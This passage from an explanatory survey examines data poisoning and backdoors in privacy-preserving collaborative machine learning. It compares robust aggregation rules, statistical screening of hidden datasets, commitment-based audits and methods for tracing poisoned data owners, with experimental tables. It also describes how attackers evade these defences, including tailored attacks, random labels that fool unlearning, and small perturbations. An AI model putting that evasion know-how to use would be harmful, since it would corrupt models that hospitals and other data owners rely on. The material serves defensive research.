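*Strong* rules keep the error within a bound that doesn't grow with the number of weights. The usual method finds the direction in which the updates differ most, removes the updates that lie far out in that direction, and repeats. This used to be too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues found a version more than 300 times faster than the older method for updates with over 8,000 weights, and it withstood all ten attacks they tried, including HiDRA. But it assumes an honest server, and finding the direction of greatest difference on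 secret shares would require many multiplications.

Experiments also show large differences between rules. Gehlhar and colleagues tested 14 rules without encryption against seven attacks, with six malicious owners out of 30. The table gives the accuracy of some of these rules without an attack and under the attack that lowered it most.

| Rule | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97% | 69% |
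| Krum | 88% | 65% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 71% |
| Median | 95% | 85% |
| FLTrust | 96% | 92% |
| FLAME | 95% | 94% |
| DnC | 97% | 95% |
| ShieldFL | 94% | 33% |
| CONTRA | 94% | 2% |

Some of these defences did worse under attack than plain averaging, which has no defence. An attack designed against Krum reduced its accuracy to 65%, while plain averaging stayed at 95% under the same attack. Simple label flipping reduced CONTRA's accuracy to 2%, compared with 74% for plain averaging. If a consortium ran CONTRA inside a protocol secure against malicious servers, it would have a proof that the servers had computed the model correctly, but the model would be just as inaccurate.

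Attacks a designer didn't anticipate are a particular concern. Choi and colleagues tested several rules on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten malicious owners out of 100, first with standard attacks and then with attacks tailored to each rule.

| Rule | Lowest accuracy, standard attacks | Accuracy, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit based on the median update | 77.8% | 21.8% |
| Size limit based on public data | 78.4% | 12.2% |
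| Distance from a reference update | 77.1% | 29.1% |
| Similarity of direction | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Size limit and accuracy test (SLVR) | 77.2% | 73.3% |

Four of the five rules offer little protection against the tailored attacks, although all five look equally good under standard attacks. Choi and colleagues made the test of their own method fairly demanding by letting malicious owners choose the scores their records would give to other updates, without having to find records that produce those scores.

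Size limits can also reject updates from honest owners. In another experiment, all owners began with MNIST digits, and some later switched to photographs of house numbers. Limits based on the original data rejected every update from the owners who switched. With the accuracy test alone, the model learned both kinds of digit.

The accuracy test needs much more computation, though. With 20 owners and ResNet-18, a fairly large image network, the test took 429 seconds per round on a simulated local network and 3,471 seconds on a slower one. These times are for a semi-honest protocol with only ten test records per owner, so the version that withstands malicious servers would take longer.

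Franzese and colleagues found that their protocol preserved the robustness of the rules it ran, so it also preserved their weaknesses. With ten malicious peers out of 50, centered clipping lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on handwritten letters when all peers had similar data, and 4.5 points when their data differed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 32.8%. The two larger losses both came from an attack called "A Little Is Enough", which uses changes small enough to pass as natural variation between honest updates.

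These figures all measure overall accuracy, which earlier experiments showed is a poor guide to backdoors. When Gehlhar and colleagues ran a backdoor attack against plain averaging, the model remained 95% accurate, but that doesn't show whether the trigger worked. Choi and colleagues' accuracy test can miss backdoors for the same reason. Lee and colleagues did measure how often backdoors succeeded, but they caution that an attack might succeed without shifting the average very far in any single round.

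## Can poisoned data be screened before training or traced afterwards?

SafeNet and robust aggregation limit the effect of poisoned data that some owners submit. The owners could also try to screen out poisoned data before training, or trace who submitted it once the model starts making suspicious mistakes. Both are difficult when nobody is allowed to look at the data.

### Testing a dataset that nobody can see

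Owners can use zero-knowledge proofs, as in Helen, to prove facts about a dataset without revealing anything else about it. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for proving that datasets pass statistical tests. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier systems could only check ranges, for example that no patient's age is negative or above 120. HOLMES can also test whether an attribute has the expected mean, variance or histogram, and whether several attributes, such as age, gender and income, have the expected joint distribution. Its main aim was to catch errors and bias, since organisations may be legally liable for a model trained on other people's data.

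In Holmes, every organisation is both a data owner and a computation server, and all but one of them may be malicious and collude. Each owner loads its dataset into the training protocol and the proof system before the parties reveal which tests they want, so it can't adjust its data to pass. If an owner pretends its network has failed and asks to start again, it must reuse the same data. A consistency check then confirms that the owner loaded the same dataset in both places. Without it, an owner could prove facts about a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one.

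The proofs save a lot of work because most of each test concerns a single owner's data. If testing one dataset takes C work, testing m owners' datasets inside ordinary MPC takes time proportional to Cm², or Cm³ if every owner has different tests. In Holmes, the owners prove their results to one another in pairs, and many pairs can work at once, so the time is proportional to Cm. Holmes uses MPC only for a small final step that compares results from different owners. For standard tests, Holmes was more than ten times faster than the alternatives.

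Testing several attributes together is harder. Five attributes with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations. To hide which combination a record belongs to, a simple protocol has to update all 100,000 counts for every record. Holmes instead gives each combination b a random sign s_b, either +1 or −1, and adds up the signs of all the records. If n_b records have combination b, the total is

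S = Σ s_b n_b,

and the average of S² over all choices of signs is Σ n_b², because the products of different counts cancel out. The owner therefore needs to prove only a modest number of such totals to give a good estimate of how uneven the distribution is. This made the test up to 10,000 times faster.

### Which poisoned datasets pass?

The corner-pixel backdoor described earlier would fail a range check, because that pixel is black in every honest image. But somebody has to think of checking that pixel, and an attacker who expects the check can build a trigger from brightness values that are each common. Counting labels might also reveal that the owner of the poisoned data has 100 more images labelled 7 than expected, but the owner can avoid this by leaving out 100 real sevens.

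Small amounts of poison are hard to detect even when a statistical test measures the right attribute. Suppose a hospital poisons 100 of its 10,000 records, and blood pressure in those records is on average one standard deviation too high. The hospital's overall mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which is no more than the typical random error in a mean of 10,000 records. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest hospitals would detect this one about 17% of the time. Honest hospitals also treat different kinds of patients, so a realistic test has to allow larger differences and would detect the poisoning even less often.

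Some poisoned data has no statistical peculiarity that a test could detect before training. In the attack by Mahloujifar and colleagues, every poisoned example could plausibly be an honest one. Even accidental flaws are easy to miss. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) mentions a skin cancer classifier that treated ruler marks as a sign of melanoma because most of its images of malignant growths contained a ruler. Anyone looking through the images could have spotted the rulers, but a test of the patients' ages would have missed them.

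The tests can reveal secrets, since everyone learns whether a dataset passed. A competitor could propose a "quality test" that a bank's dataset fails if more than a certain number of its customers are in default. Chang and colleagues advise parties not to take part in tests that might reveal sensitive facts, so each owner has to examine the tests before agreeing to them. Collusion also makes the tests less secret, because a corrupt party can tell a poisoned owner in advance which tests it will propose, though not which tests the honest parties will propose.

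Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, study a related problem, in which the trainer of a finished model must prove to a customer or regulator what the training data looked like. They point out that a dishonest trainer could pass a test of the data and then train on something else. In their cryptographic version, two semi-honest servers therefore test the secret-shared data and then train the model on the same shares. This adds a lot of overhead for someone who already has a model, but private collaborative training already runs on shares, so only the test would be extra.

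They also propose a check that takes less computation. The verifier infers the makeup of the data from the model's first layer, much as a property inference attacker would, and uses the cryptographic version only for doubtful cases or spot checks.

### Holding owners to their data

If screening misses the poison, the participants may want to examine the data after something has gone wrong. By then the training servers may have deleted their shares, so each owner would have to submit its data again, and an owner that supplied poisoned data could replace it with a clean dataset. A protocol secure against malicious servers would then audit the clean dataset correctly and find no poison.

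A commitment prevents a data owner from substituting a different dataset after training. Before training, the owner publishes a short code calculated from its dataset and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the owner cannot later find a different dataset that matches it. The servers also have to check that the shares they train on match the commitment, or the owner could commit to clean data and submit poisoned data for training.

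*Cerebro*, by Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2021), is a platform that compiles ordinary-looking programs into MPC protocols and lets a third party audit the participants' inputs after the model's release. Participants can also agree on release policies, such as withholding a joint model that is no better than their existing ones. The paper acknowledges that Cerebro offers no formal guarantee against maliciously constructed data. Its semi-honest protocol was 61 to 3,300 times faster than the one that protects against malicious parties, so participants may be tempted to go without that protection.

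Cerebro's auditor can examine only one owner's dataset at a time. That may be enough to find a hundred images with the same odd pixel. But an auditor needs the diagnosis, the model and all the datasets together to find out whose data caused a particular wrong diagnosis.

### Receipts that link data, model and prediction

Arc, the system in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, makes such audits possible. After training, the model owner gets a receipt containing commitments to every dataset, the random numbers used in training and the model. The data owners and training servers sign it. When a client asks for a prediction, the prediction servers add to the receipt commitments to the query and the answer. They and the model owner sign this longer receipt, and the client keeps it.

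If the client later requests an audit, the audit servers check the signatures and have everyone resubmit their original inputs. They compare each input with its commitment and then compute the agreed audit function on secret shares. If a hospital submits different data or a model owner submits a different model, the comparison fails and the servers can identify who is responsible. A client can't invent a prediction, because it would have no valid receipt for it.

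The comparison has to be fast, and recomputing a standard commitment on secret shares is very slow. Lycklama and colleagues avoid this by treating the dataset x₁, …, x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial,

g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d z^d.

The owner commits to this polynomial. At the audit, the servers pick a random number β and compute g(β) from their shares, which takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. The owner then proves that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at β.

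For example, the dataset (3, 5, 2) gives 2,530 at β = 10. If the owner changes the 5 to a 4, the result is 2,430 and the proof fails. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a large enough number system a changed dataset has almost no chance of passing. The owner also adds a random number it has committed to, so the revealed value gives away nothing about the data.

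The table shows the time three kinds of commitment add to private training, compared with one pass over the training data. Cerebro uses the kind in the last column, with a separate commitment for every number. The times are for three semi-honest servers on a fast local network.

| Data and model | One training pass | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
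| Census records, logistic regression | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
| CIFAR-10, image network | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| Reading comprehension, BERT | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

For the CIFAR-10 network, a client's receipt takes up 720 bytes with Arc and about 5 gigabytes with separate commitments. Arc does less well on predictions, where its checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. The checks still take only seconds for small models and a few minutes for the largest.

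### Why an audit has to name whoever stops it

Lycklama and colleagues accept security with abort for training and prediction, but it is not enough for an audit, because a guilty party would stop every audit that might expose it and blame a network fault. Arc therefore requires *identifiable abort*, which means that if a party's cheating ends the audit, the honest audit servers learn which party cheated.

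Protocols with identifiable abort, which reveal who caused an abort, are slower, so the servers first run the audit with a faster protocol that offers only security with abort. If somebody stops that run, the servers repeat the audit with the slower protocol. The culprit gains nothing from the second run because the commitments force everyone to use the same inputs.

Arc's security proof allows malicious parties in every role, including data owners who collude with servers. Any phase that uses MPC needs at least one honest server, or an honest majority if the chosen protocol requires it. The proof therefore covers the combined adversary, but shows only that this adversary cannot falsify an audit. The commitments bind a malicious owner to its poisoned data, much as Helen's proofs bind each party to one dataset, but they do not show whether the data are genuine.

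Naming the party at fault could also be unfair to honest hospitals. The comparison fails if even one number has changed, so a hospital that has deleted a patient's records at the patient's request can no longer pass it. The audit servers cannot distinguish this hospital from one that is hiding poisoned data.

### Tracing by removing one owner at a time

An audit still needs a function that finds the owner responsible for a wrong prediction. An obvious test is to remove each owner's data in turn and see whether the mistake goes away. Retraining the model for every owner would take far too long, so Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues use approximate unlearning in their system Camel, described in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*. For each owner, the servers briefly train the finished model to reduce the influence of that owner's data, then check the prediction again. Arc also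 adopts this method.

This works if a single owner holds the poison. Suppose instead that two of twenty hospitals hold the same 100 backdoored images. If the servers leave out just one of these hospitals and retrain, the model still learns the backdoor from the other's images. The prediction stays wrong, so whichever hospital was left out looks innocent.

Rose and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that clean data make up a share α of the training data and poisoned data the rest. Training minimises

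L(θ) = α L_clean(θ) + (1 − α) L_poison(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. With a backdoor, a flexible model can fit both parts as well as possible, because clean inputs never contain the trigger. Such a model minimises both terms at once, so it is optimal for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Removing one of the two poisoned hospitals lowers the poisoned share from 10% to about 5% and leaves the best models exactly the same. Only removing both would change them.

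The theorem assumes that training finds a best possible model, which real training only approximates. Approximate unlearning is also less vulnerable than retraining, because it does more than remove the data. It teaches the model to consider every label equally likely for that owner's examples, which weakens the backdoor even if another owner has copies. In an idealised calculation by Rose and colleagues, if k owners hold equal shares of the poison and there are C classes, unlearning one of them changes the model's confidence in the attacker's label from p to

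p − (p − 1/C)/k.

With ten classes and two owners whose data is poisoned, unlearning one of these owners lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label from 100% to 55%, which is easy to notice. But an attacker can give some of the poisoned images random labels, so that the model's confidence in the attacker's label is only 20%, though still higher than in any other label. Unlearning one owner then lowers it to 15%, and ordinary variation can hide a change this small.

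### Tracing by comparing gradients

UTrace, the system by Rose and colleagues, doesn't remove anything. It relies on gradients, which show how a training example would change the model's weights. If a poisoned image taught the model to make a certain mistake, its gradient should point in much the same direction as the gradient for the mistake itself. UTrace scores a training example z against a wrong prediction ẑ by

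I(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t cos(g_t(z), g_t(ẑ)),

where g_t is the gradient at a saved stage t of training and η_t is the step size at that stage. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

This score doesn't depend on how many copies of an example exist. In the two-hospital case, both hospitals hold the same 100 images, so both get the same high scores.

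UTrace scores each owner by averaging the scores of its k highest-scoring examples, because averaging over the whole dataset would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones. For CIFAR-10, k = 32 worked well for several attacks, but the best k depends on the attack. With four poisoned owners, UTrace identified nearly all the owners responsible for an ordinary backdoor at k = 32 but fewer than 40% at k = 64, while another attack was easiest to trace at k = 256. This is a limitation for a tool meant to work against all attacks, because nobody knows in advance which one to expect.

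UTrace also works after the data owners have left. During training, the servers compute each example's gradient for the last layer or two and compress it with a random projection, which roughly preserves comparisons between gradients. For CIFAR-10, they store 64 numbers per image at each of 50 stages, or 160 million numbers for 50,000 images. The model owners keep these numbers in secret shares, so an investigation is still possible after hospitals delete their patients' data.

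### How often does it find the right owner?

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with approximate unlearning on CIFAR-10, with ten owners, one to four of them poisoned. They set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1% of honest owners would exceed it after an ordinary mistake. The table gives the share of poisoned owners that each method accused.

| Attack | Unlearning, one poisoned | UTrace, one poisoned | Unlearning, four poisoned | UTrace, four poisoned |
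|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Backdoor with random labels added | 22% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Wrong labels for a group of similar images | 92% | 72% | 2% | 24% |
| Hidden backdoor, labels unchanged | 79% | 35% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Attack on one image, labels unchanged | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

UTrace is clearly better against attacks designed to fool unlearning. In the most extreme of these, the attacker also makes the backdoor depend on the model's general accuracy. Unlearning an honest owner's data then weakens the backdoor too, so honest owners look guilty. With one owner in ten whose data was poisoned, UTrace got a perfect average ranking score of 1, while unlearning got 0.32, barely above the score of about 0.29 for a random order.

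Neither method is reliable against the attacks in the last two rows, which make small changes to images and leave their labels correct. But the threshold makes UTrace look worse than it is. In the attack on a single image, UTrace flagged no one when four owners had poisoned data, yet the owner it ranked highest was always one of the four. Its ranking may still help start an investigation when no owner's score meets the threshold.

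UTrace wrongly accused at most 0.4% of honest owners in any experimental setting, compared with up to 2.5% for unlearning. Even a low rate can produce many false accusations, because most of a model's mistakes have nothing to do with poison. If twenty honest hospitals investigate 1,000 such mistakes and each hospital has a 0.1% chance of being accused each time, they can expect about 20 false accusations.

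Most of the computing time is spent before anyone reports a mistake. On a local network, UTrace took 1,372 hours (57 days) to prepare the CIFAR-10 gradients with a protocol secure against malicious servers, and 374 hours with the semi-honest version. Camel's preparation took about twice as long in both cases, roughly as long as training the model. An investigation under the malicious-server protocol then took about three minutes with UTrace and 27 seconds with Camel. On a slower network, it took about six hours with UTrace and 73 minutes with Camel.

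### Who might interfere with an investigation?

UTrace assumes a combined adversary that can control a minority of the data owners, a minority of the model owners and a minority of the servers at the same time. The adversary may also know exactly how the tracing works. Owners with poisoned data must be a minority because UTrace looks for owners whose scores stand out from the rest.

The clients who report mistakes have to be honest. A malicious client could report a correct diagnosis as wrong, and UTrace would then point to the hospitals whose data best support that diagnosis, which are probably honest. Rose and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic commitments to deal with malicious clients. Receipts like Arc's would prove that the service made the prediction, but not that the prediction was wrong, so someone trustworthy would still have to confirm the correct diagnosis.

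Reports could also be used to spy on data owners. UTrace publishes no scores for individual examples, because these could reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. But a malicious client and a corrupt model owner, who sees the ranking of hospitals, might together submit a patient's scan and see which hospital ranks first. Rose and colleagues don't test this attack.

An attacker could also try to avoid detection by changing how the model represents images in its earlier layers, so that the poison's gradients no longer resemble those of the mistake. Rose and colleagues mention this possibility but know of no such attack.

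### What this adds to protection against a combined adversary

The table assumes that participants choose protocols secure against malicious servers.

| Method | Corrupt servers allowed | What it adds | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | All but one | Every dataset passes the agreed tests | Poison that looks normal in those tests |
| Cerebro | All but one | An auditor can examine the data an owner really used | Which dataset caused a wrong prediction |
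| Arc | All but one per phase, or a minority, depending on the protocol | Nobody can swap data or stop an audit anonymously | Whether the data are honest, and owners who no longer have them |
| Camel | Depends on the protocol | Suspects when one owner holds the poison | Poison shared by several owners, and attacks on unlearning |
| UTrace | A minority | Suspects even when several owners share the poison | Subtle poison and false reports |

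The second requirement in Chaudhari and colleagues' definition is that a model still predicts correctly with t poisoned owners. None of these methods provably meets it. Holmes restricts what a poisoned owner can submit, but no theorem bounds the harm from a dataset that passes its tests. Tracing starts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't prevent the first false diagnosis.

Tracing can still make the assumption about t more realistic for the next training run, because the hospitals can exclude an owner they have caught. It may also deter owners from cheating deliberately. It won't deter an intruder who alters a hospital's records without the hospital's knowledge, and the hospital identified by the audit is then also a victim.
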